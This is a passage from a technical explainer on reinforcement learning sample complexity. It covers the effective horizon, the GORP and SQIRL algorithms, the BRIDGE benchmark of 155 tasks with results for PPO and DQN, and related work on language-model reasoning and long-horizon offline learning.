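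| Partial credit, immediate payment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 1 |
| Partial credit, payment at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 10 |
| Combination lock, deep search | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.9 million | 10 |
| Combination lock, many rollouts | 1 | 16,000 | 9.8 | 4.8 million | 10 |

Both the lock and the delayed version of partial credit give a reward only at the last step. With partial credit, that reward always reflects a correct first action, even if the later actions are random. In the lock, random play after a correct first action earns the reward only if the other nine actions are also right, which happens once in 19,683 attempts.

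Episode length also matters much less than in the worst case. In a 100-step episode with partial credit, GORP needs 30,000 environment steps, while trying half of all action sequences would take about 2.6 × 10⁴⁹.

### Depth and the cost of telling actions apart

The table's two lines for the lock show that H combines two different quantities, the search depth k and the number of rollouts m. The term log_A(m) expresses the rollouts in the same unit as depth, so multiplying m by A raises H by one, just as searching one step deeper does. This is convenient for measuring how much sampling is needed, because either change multiplies the amount by A.

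A learner can open the lock without deep search. If it sets k = 1 and plays about 16,000 rollouts for each first action, it has an even chance of getting the whole list right. Only the correct action can lead to the reward, so a single successful rollout is enough to identify it. With or without deep search, the learner needs millions of steps, and H is close to 10. We therefore can't tell from a large H alone whether a task requires looking far ahead. The smallest k for which the task is k-QVI-solvable is more informative, and for the lock it is 1.

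Noise can also raise m. Suppose every correct action gives a reward of 1, even after earlier mistakes. The first action then changes the expected total by 1, but the nine random actions after it add anything from 0 to 9, so a wrong first action can easily score higher than the correct one in a single comparison. Ten rollouts per action give GORP a better than even chance of getting the full list of actions right, so H is at most 1 + log₃(10), or about 3.1, and GORP uses at most 3,000 steps. If the rewards in this task arrive immediately, W is only 1, because a learner that ignores later rewards also avoids their noise. Random rollouts are therefore not always the more efficient way to judge a position.

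Laidlaw and colleagues make the dependence on noise precise in a bound that applies when rewards are never negative and the task is k-QVI-solvable:

H_k ≤ k + max log_A(Q^k(s, a) V*(s) / Δ(s)²) + log_A(6 log(2TA^k)).

A log without a base is the natural logarithm. V*(s) is the highest return obtainable from state s, and Δ(s) is the gap in Q^k between the best action and the best suboptimal action. The maximum covers all actions in all states that an optimal policy visits.

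The gap has the strongest influence on the bound because it is squared. Halving it while the other quantities stay the same quadruples the number of rollouts the bound allows for. In backgammon, for example, Tesauro and Galperin found that competing moves frequently differ by only about 0.01 points, while a game is worth between 1 and 3 points to the winner. They estimated that choosing reliably would take 10,000 or more rollouts for each of about 20 legal moves. Dropping clearly inferior or practically equal moves during the rollouts reduced the total to several tens of thousands.

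The proof bounds the probability that GORP ever chooses an inferior action. It makes this mistake at a given time step only if some sequence that starts with an inferior action scores at least as high as the best sequence. The true averages of the two differ by at least Δ. Every return lies between 0 and V*, and its average is at most the largest Q^k, so its variance is at most V* times the largest Q^k. Bernstein's inequality uses the range and variance of independent samples to limit how often their average is far from the true mean. With the number of rollouts in the bound, the chance that a particular inferior sequence scores at least as high as the best one is at most 1/(2TA^k). There are fewer than A^k such sequences at each of T steps, so the chance of any mistake in the whole run is at most one half.

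The bound holds for the ten-step examples, but it is loose. It gives 5.6 for partial credit with immediate reward, where H is 1, and 12.9 for the lock, where H is just under 10. The last term alone contributes 2.9 in both cases. A single unfavourable state can also make the bound very large, even if GORP would almost never reach that state, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a more elaborate numerical method for their benchmark tasks.

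### Tasks with a single goal

The lock belongs to a large class of tasks that never require deep search. Laidlaw and colleagues define a goal task as one that gives a reward of 1 for reaching any of a set of goal states and no reward for anything else. Once the agent reaches a goal state, it stays there. They prove that every goal task is 1-QVI-solvable if the rollout policy has a nonzero probability of taking every action in every state.

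If the goal is still reachable after an action, some continuation reaches it, and random play has a nonzero probability of following that continuation. The action's value under random play is therefore above zero. If the goal is no longer reachable, the value is exactly zero. Since every success gives the same reward, any action with a value above zero is optimal, and the learner does not need to rank these actions correctly.

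The number of rollouts depends on p, the smallest probability that random play reaches the goal after an action that leaves it reachable. The chance that m rollouts all miss is at most (1 − p)^m, which is no more than e^(−pm). With m = log(2T)/p this comes to 1/(2T) per time step, and to at most one half over the whole episode. The theorem follows:

H ≤ 1 + log_A(log(2T)/p).

For the lock, p is 1/19,683 and the bound is about 11, with all but 1 of that coming from the rollouts. If the lock had 100 steps, p would be 1/3⁹⁹. One step of lookahead with exact values would still be enough, but no learner could play enough random rollouts to estimate those values. A task can therefore need only one step of lookahead and still be practically impossible to learn by random exploration.

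In an easier case, Laidlaw and colleagues consider a small empty room in which the agent turns left, turns right or moves forward to reach a green square. Episodes last 100 steps, and p is about 1/729. The theorem gives H ≤ 8.5, but their numerical method shows H is below 1.7. The theorem's bound is looser because it must be based on the smallest probability anywhere in the task, including in states with barely enough time left to reach the goal. GORP starts with plenty of time and rarely reaches such states.

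The theorem assumes that all successes are worth the same. If a task has a small reward that is easy to reach and a large one that random play seldom finds, the small reward can have the higher value under random play. One step of lookahead then leads the agent to the small reward.

In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to language models. They treat solving a mathematics problem as a task in which each action adds one token to the answer, with a reward at the end if the answer is correct. They prove that choosing the token with the highest value under uniformly random continuation is optimal. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues already covers this setting because it is a goal task, although He, Ye and colleagues describe earlier support for the values of random play as mainly empirical.

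Again, the theorem identifies the right action, but finding it can take a lot of computation. Random strings of tokens almost never form a correct solution, so p is tiny. In a test with four letters and three steps, 4 of the 64 possible strings earned a reward, and the method found one of them. For real problems, He and colleagues started from a pretrained language model and used its own parameters to represent the values. On three sets of competition problems, the trained model's average success rate with one attempt was 8.2 points higher than with existing methods. This is evidence for their training method, but it does not show that anyone can estimate the value of truly random text.

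### A lower bound for every algorithm

GORP is wasteful, so its exponential cost might seem to be its own fault. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for some tasks it is not. For any A, T and H, and for any learning algorithm, there is a task with an effective horizon of at most H on which the algorithm needs at least

T⌊T/H⌋(⌈A^H/2⌉ − 1)

environment steps (the brackets around T/H mean rounding down). The proof joins several short combination locks end to end. Each lock is H steps long and pays 1 when the agent opens it. The learner must find the combination of each lock by trial, and nothing it learns about one helps with the next. GORP solves such a task with k = H and m = 1.

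With three actions, ten steps and H = 5, the task consists of two locks. The lower bound is 10 × 2 × 121 = 2,420 steps, and GORP takes 10² × 3⁵ = 24,300. In general, GORP takes roughly 2H times as many steps as the lower bound, a factor that is small compared with A^H. When H equals T, there is only one lock and the lower bound becomes the worst-case bound.

Despite the bound, a task with a large H can still be easy for some algorithms. In the proof, each sequence of actions leads to a new state, so observing the state doesn't help, but many tasks have far fewer states. Suppose the ten-step lock has only eleven, ten positions along the correct path and one dead end. An algorithm called R-MAX assigns every untried action the highest possible reward, which steers it toward those actions. In deterministic tasks it needs at most S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states. That is at most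 330 steps for this lock, compared with millions for GORP, which does not use the states it observes. H measures how hard a task is for learners that explore at random, as PPO and DQN largely do.

### Replacing random play with a pretrained policy

The rollouts in line 3 of GORP can use any exploration policy, not just a random one, and H is then defined for that policy. The worst-case bound and W do not depend on the learner's starting policy, so neither can reflect the benefit of prior training.

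Suppose earlier training has produced a policy that picks the correct action in the ten-step lock 90 percent of the time. After a correct first action, it completes the sequence with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, compared with one in 19,683 for random play. By the goal-task theorem, eight rollouts per action are enough. H drops from nearly 10 to less than 3, and the number of steps required falls from millions to 2,400. The lock has not changed, so H depends on how a task is explored as well as on the task.

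A bad exploration policy can make k = 1 impractical. If it picks the correct action only 10 percent of the time, it completes the sequence about once in a billion attempts. If it never picks one of the correct actions, no number of rollouts will help at k = 1. Even then, H cannot exceed 10, because a search to full depth doesn't use the exploration policy.

GORP avoids some of this because it tries every action at the start of each lookahead. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning can learn the result of an action only after its policy chooses it. Laidlaw and colleagues analyze two variants of GORP that share this weakness: PG-GORP, which resembles the policy-gradient methods from which PPO developed, and FQI-GORP, which resembles DQN. The bounds on the number of samples they need are similar to GORP's, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy neglects actions. For PG-GORP, this factor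 is the largest value of 1/(Aπ(a|s)), where A is the number of actions and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. With three actions and a lowest probability of 1 percent, it is about 33. For FQI-GORP, the factor is raised to the power k, the lookahead depth, so at a depth of three it is about 37,000. When Laidlaw and colleagues pretrained policies for their experiments, they therefore added a term to the training objective that discouraged very low probabilities.

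Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar dependence for language models. Their "coverage coefficient" is the largest ratio, across responses, of the optimal policy's probability of giving a response to the pretrained model's. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the pretrained model before a good one appears, so it corresponds to 1/p. In the ten-step lock, it would be 59,049 for random play and about 2.9 for the policy that is right 90 percent of the time.

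Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework must draw a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient, up to a limit set by how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model. An algorithm can need far fewer graded answers than samples, because it can explore strategically and request feedback only on informative answers. Under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores token by token depends only on how well the model covers good individual tokens, which can be far better than its coverage of complete answers.

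## Exact measurements on 155 benchmark tasks

Calculating how much lookahead a task needs requires the exact value of random play in every state, and for many popular benchmark games nobody knew even the number of states. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic tasks, each with a complete table of states, rewards and transitions. They used these tables to calculate the smallest k for which each task is k-QVI-solvable, the effective planning window W, and an upper bound on the effective horizon H. They also trained PPO and DQN on every task to see which of these quantities predicts how well deep reinforcement learning performs.

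### Listing every state

The tasks come from three collections that researchers often use to test deep reinforcement learning.

| Collection | Contents | Tasks | Steps per episode (T) | Tasks with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Console games | 67, from 39 games | 10–200 | 29 |
| Procgen | Games with randomly generated levels | 55, from 14 games | 10–100 | 42 |
| MiniGrid | Gridworlds with doors, keys and obstacles | 33 | 100 | 33 |

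For each task, a program started from the first state, tried every action, and recorded the reward and next state in a table. It repeated this for every new state it found until none within the time limit remained. It then merged states that showed the same screen, gave the same rewards and led to the same next states. One saved state of the Atari simulator takes 10 to 12 kilobytes, so 100 million would fill more than a terabyte without compression. Building and analyzing a table took from under a minute to about five days. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) released the tables and training results from *BRIDGE* as a 25.5-gigabyte dataset.

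They dropped any version of a game with more than 100 million states, so most episodes outside MiniGrid are short. Of the 155 tasks, 62 last only ten steps. Eighteen of the 57 Atari games they considered are missing altogether, some because even ten steps led to too many states.

An Atari agent usually picks a new action every 4 frames, or 15 times a second. In nearly all the Atari tasks in BRIDGE, it picks one every 30 frames, or twice a second, which fits more playing time into a small number of steps. Even so, the longest tasks cover only 100 seconds of play.

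### When the best action under random play is optimal

In 104 of the 155 tasks, k is 1, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest exact value under random play earns the highest possible return. Laidlaw and colleagues trained PPO and DQN for five million steps on each task, running each algorithm five times with each of two settings. They counted a task as solved if the median run with the better setting found an optimal policy.

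| | Tasks | Solved by PPO | Solved by DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 104 | 80 (77%) | 85 (82%) |
| k > 1 | 51 | 15 (29%) | 32 (63%) |

Laidlaw and colleagues emphasize the result for PPO, which was far more likely to succeed when k was 1. The difference is much smaller in the DQN column, which was counted from the individual results in their appendix. PPO solved 15 tasks where k was greater than 1, and in most of them k was between 2 and 7.

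More than half of the 104 tasks are goal tasks, for which theory guarantees that k is 1. Every MiniGrid task gives a reward of 1 for success and nothing else. In 23 Procgen levels, from six games including Maze and CoinRun, the highest return is 10, which appears to be a single reward for finishing the level. These 56 tasks would have a k of 1 at any length, so they are weak evidence of how often the property holds elsewhere. Of the other 99 tasks, 48 have a k of 1.

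The MiniGrid tasks are also shorter than their nominal horizon suggests. Episodes can last 100 steps, but the shortest solutions take 5 to 46 steps. W equals the length of the shortest solution in these tasks.

Goal tasks also account for 18 of the 24 cases in which k is 1 but PPO failed, because random play rarely reaches the goal. One Maze level lasts 100 steps and has nine actions. Its bound on H is 40.3, and the lookahead depth contributes only 1 of that. PPO and DQN did not learn to reach the exit, and neither did GORP with 100 million steps.

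### Predicting how much experience PPO and DQN need

Laidlaw and colleagues compared two estimates, T²A^H environment steps (based on H) and T²A^W environment steps (based on W), with three bounds. These were the worst-case bound, the R-MAX bound for strategic exploration, and a covering bound, which counts the steps of random play needed to try every action in every state.

The bounds can differ enormously. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. For a 50-step version with three actions, the worst-case bound is about 1.8 × 10²⁵ steps, the bound based on W is about 2.5 × 10²⁴, and the bound based on H is 18 million. In practice, GORP needed 5.4 million steps, PPO 329,000 and DQN 40,000.

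The table below gives three measures of how well each bound predicts the results, with PPO first and DQN second. The rank correlation covers only tasks that the algorithm solved, and is 1 if the bound ranks them in exactly the right order of difficulty. The median error is the factor by which the bound and the actual number of steps typically differ. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsolved task has a higher bound than a randomly chosen solved one, so guessing would give 0.5.

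| Bound | Rank correlation (PPO / DQN) | Median error (PPO / DQN) | AUROC (PPO / DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ / 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.57 / 0.67 |
| Covering | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6.3 million / 3.9 million | 0.78 / 0.86 |
| R-MAX | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 0.68 / 0.67 |
| W | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| H | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |

H ranks the tasks by difficulty best for both algorithms. The R-MAX bound is slightly closer in absolute terms but ranks them poorly. W ranks them fairly well but typically overestimates the difficulty by a factor of around 100,000. The numbers of steps that PPO and DQN needed correlate at 0.77, so H predicts PPO's results about as well as DQN's results do.

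H has a smaller advantage in predicting whether DQN will solve a task at all. With the best cutoff, H is correct for 86 percent of tasks, while W and the covering bound are each correct for 85 percent. Always predicting success would be correct for 75 percent. The advantage is larger for PPO, where H is correct for 86 percent of tasks, W for 75 percent, and always predicting success for 61 percent.

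The number of steps GORP actually needed was closer to deep reinforcement learning's than the bound was, typically differing from PPO's by a factor of 7 and from DQN's by a factor of 11. According to the individual results in Laidlaw and colleagues' appendix, GORP needed fewer steps than DQN in only about a third of the tasks, although they write that it did so in more than half.

H can greatly overestimate the difficulty of a task in which similar situations recur. In a 30-step version of Pong, a simple table-tennis game, k is 6. GORP needed 84 million steps, enough to try every sequence of six actions twice at every time step (30² × 6⁶ × 2). PPO needed 141,000 steps and DQN 97,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a neural network learns to hit the ball once and then reuses that skill in every rally, whereas GORP has to work out each action on its list separately. Because H is defined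 by GORP's performance, it doesn't account for this kind of generalization.

### Changing the rewards or the starting policy

If H measures difficulty, it should also predict the effect of making a task easier, for example through reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks, with rewards for getting closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. An agent that undoes its progress toward the goal loses the reward it gained for it, so the best policy stays the same.

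They then compared the predicted and actual changes in the number of steps, using only tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping. The worst-case, covering and R-MAX bounds do not depend on the rewards, so they predict no change.

| Prediction based on | PPO correlation | PPO median error | DQN correlation | DQN median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 12 |
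| W | 0.20 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 12 |
| No change | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.9 |

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that H does well for both algorithms, but for DQN, W's correlation is twice H's. Predicting no change also gives the smallest median error for both algorithms, because shaping typically changed the number of steps by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. H therefore gives some indication of where shaping will help PPO most, but it predicts the size of the effect poorly.

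They also ran PPO on 82 tasks with a pretrained starting policy. They trained a network to imitate recorded human play for Atari, and trained one on 500 levels that are not in BRIDGE for Procgen. They ran every state of a task through the network to get the policy's exact action probabilities, then recalculated H with that policy in place of random play. They report that H accurately predicted how the change of starting policy affected PPO, while the covering bound's predictions were very inaccurate.

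### The same game at different lengths

Most of the Atari games appear in BRIDGE at only one length, but four appear at six or more. In Atlantis the player defends a city against passing ships, and in Breakout the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The table gives the smallest sufficient k for each length, with W in brackets.

| Steps (T) | Atlantis | Breakout | Freeway | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
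| 10 | 1 (3) | 1 (5) | 1 (6) | – |
| 20 | 1 (3) | 1 (13) | 1 (13) | 1 (5) |
| 30 | 19 (23) | 4 (29) | 1 (26) | 6 (18) |
| 40 | 5 (9) | 4 (29) | 1 (35) | 6 (23) |
| 50 | 12 (38) | 3 (20) | 1 (44) | 13 (25) |
| 70 | 47 (50) | 40 (61) | 1 (66) | 20 (25) |
| 100 | – | 74 (75) | 39 (67) | 42 (25) |
| 200 | – | 105 (108) | 3 (150) | – |

In Breakout, k rises from 1 to 105, which is more than half the length of the longest episode. It also rises in Pong and, less steadily, in Atlantis. Freeway needs only one step of lookahead at lengths up to 70, but 39 steps at a length of 100 and 3 at 200. Among the Atari tasks, k is 1 in 23 of the 41 that last fewer than 30 steps, but in only 6 of the 26 longer ones, and four of those six are versions of Freeway. These measurements contradict the idea that a game can be made longer without increasing the lookahead needed for perfect play.

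Part of the increase comes from requiring perfect play, because avoiding the loss of a single point can require a much larger k. The next table shows what the algorithms earned in some of the tasks with a large k. PPO and DQN had 5 million steps. GORP had 100 million, but it still could not search ten steps ahead in any of these tasks because there were too many action sequences to try.

| Task and length | Sufficient k | Random play | PPO | DQN | GORP | Highest possible |
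|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis, 70 | 47 | 147 | 8,900 | 8,900 | 10,900 | 11,100 |
| Breakout, 70 | 40 | 0.2 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 22 |
| Breakout, 200 | 105 | 0.2 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 60 |
| Freeway, 100 | 39 | 0.3 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Pong, 100 | 42 | −16.9 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

In Freeway, an agent needs 39 steps of lookahead only for the 13th crossing, which may barely fit into 100 steps. GORP made 12 crossings with a much shallower search. In Atlantis, GORP earned 98 percent of the maximum score. In both games, an agent that accepts slightly less than the maximum would need far fewer than k steps of lookahead.

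In the longest version of Breakout, GORP earned 17 of 60 points, and PPO and DQN did no better. Exact optimality does not explain these scores as easily. The cause could be shallow search. It could also be too few rollouts, because random play hardly ever scores in Breakout, which makes GORP's estimates very noisy. Calculating the return of greedy play at each depth with exact values would distinguish between the two explanations, and the tables in BRIDGE contain the information needed.

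Even for perfect play, k can overstate the depth a learner needs. A depth is sufficient only if every greedy policy is optimal, including those that break ties badly, but GORP only needs to find one optimal list of actions in half of its runs. In one level of FruitBot, a Procgen game, k is 13. There are 2.5 trillion sequences of 13 actions, yet GORP found an optimal policy in 40 million steps, so it must have searched less deeply. A shallower search can succeed through a lucky choice between tied actions or a helpful error in a noisy average.

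In Pong, k also rises because random play becomes a worse guide as the game gets longer. W stays at 25 for episodes of 50, 70 and 100 steps, so an agent that looks 25 steps ahead, or about 12 seconds, and ignores everything later can play all three versions perfectly. If it adds the value of random play after its search, it must look 42 steps ahead in the 100-step version. A random player loses a point roughly every three seconds, so this agent expects to lose points in each new rally. It may therefore prolong the current rally when it could win the point.

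The long actions in BRIDGE make its values of k hard to compare with those of ordinary Atari games. The 105 steps in Breakout cover about 52 seconds, which would be nearly 800 decisions at the usual rate of 15 a second. Random play probably also works better when each action lasts half a second, because the player moves further in one direction before changing course. At the usual rate, many of the random movements would cancel out.

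The limit on the number of states also affects which games have long versions. Outside MiniGrid, only 14 tasks last 50 steps or more. They come from five games, Maze and the four in the table above, whose states multiply slowly enough to stay under the limit. Games with many objects that react to the player exceed it within a few seconds of play, so BRIDGE contains no measurements of how k grows in them. In three of the 14 long tasks, k is 1.

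### Judging actions by an improving policy

All these values of k are for an agent that always judges the future by random play. PPO and DQN begin with nearly random behaviour but later judge actions by policies that have already improved. Karwowski and Douglas (2026) studied a simple version of this process in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*. Their agent chooses each action in proportion to its chance of leading to success, given a fixed assumption about the agent's later actions. They call a policy incoherent if the agent's later behaviour does not match that assumption.

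In their example, an agent racing through the mountains chooses first between a ridge and a forest, then between two paths. On the ridge, one path always succeeds and the other leads into a chasm. In the forest, both paths succeed with probability 3/4. If the second choice is random, the agent succeeds half the time on the ridge, so the forest looks better. An agent that looks one step ahead and assumes random play after that therefore chooses the forest, while one that looks two steps ahead finds the safe path along the ridge.

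The agent can also discover the ridge without a deeper search. In the first round of training, it learns to avoid the chasm whenever it reaches that fork, but it still chooses the ridge only 40 percent of the time. In the next round, it judges the ridge by its own improved behaviour, and the probability of choosing it rises to 47 percent, then to 54 percent one round later. Karwowski and Douglas prove that the expected return never falls from one round to the next in their setting, and that the policy approaches an optimal one if the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability. This kind of improvement may partly explain why DQN solved 32 of the 51 tasks in BRIDGE with a k above 1.

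Karwowski and Douglas also tested whether incoherence is related to the effective horizon, using 140 small, randomly generated deterministic tasks with 4 to 122 states. For each task, they estimated H by simulation and measured the incoherence of the policy after the first round. The correlation was 0.244 (95 percent confidence interval 0.082 to 0.394), so one quantity accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Incoherence correlated more strongly, at 0.395, with how often the best action under random play differed from the optimal one. They see these results as support for the idea that deep reinforcement learning struggles when random play is a misleading guide, but they did not train PPO or DQN on the 140 tasks.

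## Experiments with neural networks: random events, full-length games and distant goals

GORP returns a fixed list of actions, which is enough for the deterministic tasks in BRIDGE but not for tasks with random events. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built a version that uses neural networks and can react to what happens. They tested it on randomized versions of the BRIDGE tasks and on full-length games. Researchers who trained networks on long robotics tasks later found that length itself causes problems, even when an agent has plenty of data.

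### Why GORP fails when outcomes are random

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.7 or enter a room. In the room, a light is red or green with equal probability, and pressing the button of the same colour earns 1. An agent that looks at the light always earns 1, so it should enter. But every fixed sequence of actions that begins with entering earns only 0.5 on average, because it fixes the button before the light is visible. GORP compares fixed sequences, so with enough rollouts it takes the 0.7 at any lookahead depth.

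Value iteration handles the example correctly if it averages over the possible next states:

Qⁱ⁺¹(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[max over a′ of Qⁱ(s′, a′)].

The maximum is inside the average (E), so the agent can choose a different action in each state it might reach. Under random play, entering the room is worth 0.5, so an agent with k = 1 takes the 0.7 instead. One round of value iteration raises the value of entering to 1, so the task is 2-QVI-solvable.

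Randomness also undermines GORP's averages, which depend on returning to the same state for every rollout. If moves sometimes don't have their intended effect, the same sequence of moves leads to different states, and in a complex game the agent may never see any of them twice.

### SQIRL: regression instead of averaging

The new algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), estimates the value of an unfamiliar state by generalizing from similar ones. Like GORP, it has a lookahead depth k and a rollout count m, and it learns one time step at a time. For time step i, it does the following:

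1. Play m episodes, using the policies already learned for the steps before i and random actions from step i onwards.
2. Train a network to predict, from the state and action at step i + k − 1, the total reward in the rest of the episode.
3. If k is greater than 1, work backwards to step i. At each step, train the network to predict the immediate reward plus the highest value it has learned for the next state.
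4. From now on, take the action with the highest predicted value at step i.

Line 2 is ordinary regression. A network trained to predict a noisy quantity learns to predict its average, and the average return of random play is the random policy's Q-function. Line 3 is fitted Q-iteration, which is value iteration with a network's predictions in place of a table. In the example with the light, the network learns in line 2 that the matching button is worth 1 and the other 0, and then in line 3 that entering the room is worth 1.

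SQIRL explores by playing at random, while GORP deliberately tries every sequence of k actions. In random play, a particular sequence comes up about once in A^k episodes, so the number of episodes SQIRL needs still grows as A^k.

For each time step, SQIRL collects data by following a fixed opening policy and then playing at random. The network therefore only has to make good predictions for the kinds of states it has already seen, which neural networks usually do well. PPO and DQN are harder to analyze because the policy they are learning also determines which data they collect.

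To measure difficulty in random tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues define a stochastic effective horizon, the smallest value over all k of

k + log_A(1/Δ²).

Here Δ is the smallest gap in Q^k, across all states, between the best action and the best suboptimal one, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The definition includes only values of k for which the task is k-QVI-solvable. It depends only on the task, whereas the original H depends on how well GORP performs. In the ten-step combination lock with three actions, the gap at k = 1 is 1/19,683, which gives a value of 1 + 18 = 19. At k = 10 the gap is 1, which gives a value of 10. The stochastic effective horizon is therefore 10, and H is slightly lower.

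They prove that the number of environment steps SQIRL needs is exponential in this quantity, not in T. It also grows with the cube of T, with k, with the complexity of the functions the network can represent, and with the accuracy required. This bound is larger than their bound for GORP in deterministic tasks by roughly a factor of T times the complexity, divided by the permitted loss.

The guarantee for general networks includes a further factor of about 5^k, because each round of fitted Q-iteration can slightly more than double the previous round's error. That factor is 3,125 at k = 5 and nearly 10^70 at k = 100, so the guarantee is useful only for shallow lookahead. Strategic exploration avoids the exponential growth in tabular tasks, but its guarantees do not cover networks in general.

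### The BRIDGE tasks with sticky actions

Laidlaw and colleagues added randomness to all 155 tasks with "sticky actions", a standard technique in which the simulator has a 25 percent chance at each step of repeating the previous action. They then calculated the smallest k at which greedy play earns at least 95 percent of the optimal return, measured from the lowest possible return. This k was 1 in more than half of the tasks and between 2 and 5 in many others. These results are not directly comparable with those for the deterministic tasks, where they required exact optimality.

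Each algorithm was trained for 5 million steps, and a task counted as solved if the average return over 100 test episodes reached the exact optimum.

| Algorithm | Tasks solved (of 155) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85 percent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. The number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's. SQIRL typically took about 1.4 times as many steps as PPO and about as many as DQN. These results support the idea that PPO and DQN succeed in many of the same tasks as an algorithm that looks at most five steps ahead and relies on random play for the rest, and for some of the same reasons.

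SQIRL had the advantage of much more tuning. For each task, Laidlaw and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 5 and searched for the smallest m that worked, whereas they tried two settings each for PPO and DQN. The reported step counts exclude this search. The 69 successes show that a suitable shallow setting exists for those tasks, but not that it can be found without a long search. Laidlaw and colleagues do not claim that SQIRL is as practical as PPO or DQN.

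The test for success was also lenient, because each run had up to 500 chances to pass and an average over 100 episodes can be too high by luck. In 50-step Breakout, for example, PPO's best average was 2.84, which is higher than the 2.69 that the optimal policy earns.

SQIRL did much worse on longer tasks. Of the 14 tasks outside MiniGrid that last 50 steps or more, PPO solved five, DQN two and SQIRL none. The table shows the best average returns in the longest version of each of four games.

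| Task and length | Optimal | PPO | DQN | SQIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis, 70 | 7,933 | 6,051 | 3,222 | 5,456 |
| Breakout, 200 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 0.78 | 2.50 |
| Freeway, 200 | 23.8 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 20.9 |
| Pong, 100 | −1.4 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −9.1 |

SQIRL could fail on a long task for lack of data, even if shallow lookahead (k = 1) were sufficient. It collects new episodes for every time step, so if all episodes run to the limit, 5 million steps allow 50,000 episodes per time step in a ten-step task but only 125 in a 200-step task. Sharing one network and a store of recent data across time steps partly makes up for this.

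Randomness made Breakout much easier to play optimally. With sticky actions, the best possible average score in 200 steps falls from 60 points to 3.08, and PPO reached this optimum. The optimum is the same for 100-step episodes, so even the best policy apparently almost always loses the ball before step 100. The nominal horizon of 200 therefore overstates the task's effective length.

### Full-length Atari games

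Three of the same researchers had earlier run GORP on seven complete Atari games, with episodes of up to 27,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play. The games were deterministic and ended when the player lost a life. GORP used k = 1, with m tuned for each game. Over 50 million training steps, it outperformed both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three others.

To test SQIRL, Laidlaw and colleagues used the standard setup with sticky actions, except that episodes continued after the agent lost a life. They trained every algorithm for 10 million steps on Beam Rider, Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. GORP performed poorly. SQIRL, again with the best k from 1 to 5, earned more than both PPO and DQN in three games and less than both in two.

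These games have too many states to calculate the optimal return or the smallest sufficient k. The similar learning curves show that short lookahead evaluated using random play can earn about as much as PPO and DQN from the same amount of experience, but not that any of the algorithms plays close to optimally. In the deterministic 200-step Breakout task, for example, GORP performed about as well as PPO and DQN, but all three earned less than a third of the maximum.

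GORP may not have chosen all the actions in a full-length game. With six actions and one rollout each, a single decision can take 6 × 27,000 = 162,000 steps, so 50 million steps might allow only 308 decisions, or about 20 seconds of play. Most episodes end much sooner, which lets GORP get further into the game, but its scores are weak evidence of how well it would plan a whole game.

### Errors that build up with length

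DQN learns before an episode ends by bootstrapping: it trains its estimate for each state towards the immediate reward plus its own estimate for the next state. Any error in the later estimate therefore carries over to the earlier one. If every step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, an estimate 4,096 steps from the goal is wrong by about 41. An n-step method adds up n actual rewards before it uses an estimate. With n = 64, only 64 estimates connect that state to the goal, and the same error in each adds up to 0.64.

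*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a version of the combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. The training data covered correct and incorrect actions evenly throughout the lock, so the agent did not need to explore.

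As the lock got longer, the success rate of ordinary DQN fell faster than that of a 64-step version. Both fitted their training targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's values were much further from the true ones, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and different learning rates helped little or not at all. The errors are largest where the agent most needs accurate values, because a wrong action in the first state adds only one step, while the value there is around −4,000 in the longest lock.

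Park and colleagues then studied four simulated robotics tasks. In one, a robot arm has to move eight cubes into position. In two others, it has to solve button puzzles with 20 or 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze. The agents learned "offline", meaning only from recorded data. The recordings showed scripted robots moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places. Each recording lasted 1,000 steps, or 4,000 in the maze, and the data sets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion steps.

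None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps of data, and all four failed completely with eight cubes. Using networks with up to 591 million parameters did not fix this. The methods generally improved with more data when there were only two cubes or 16 buttons. That comparison does not isolate the effect of task length, because adding cubes also multiplies the number of possible arrangements.

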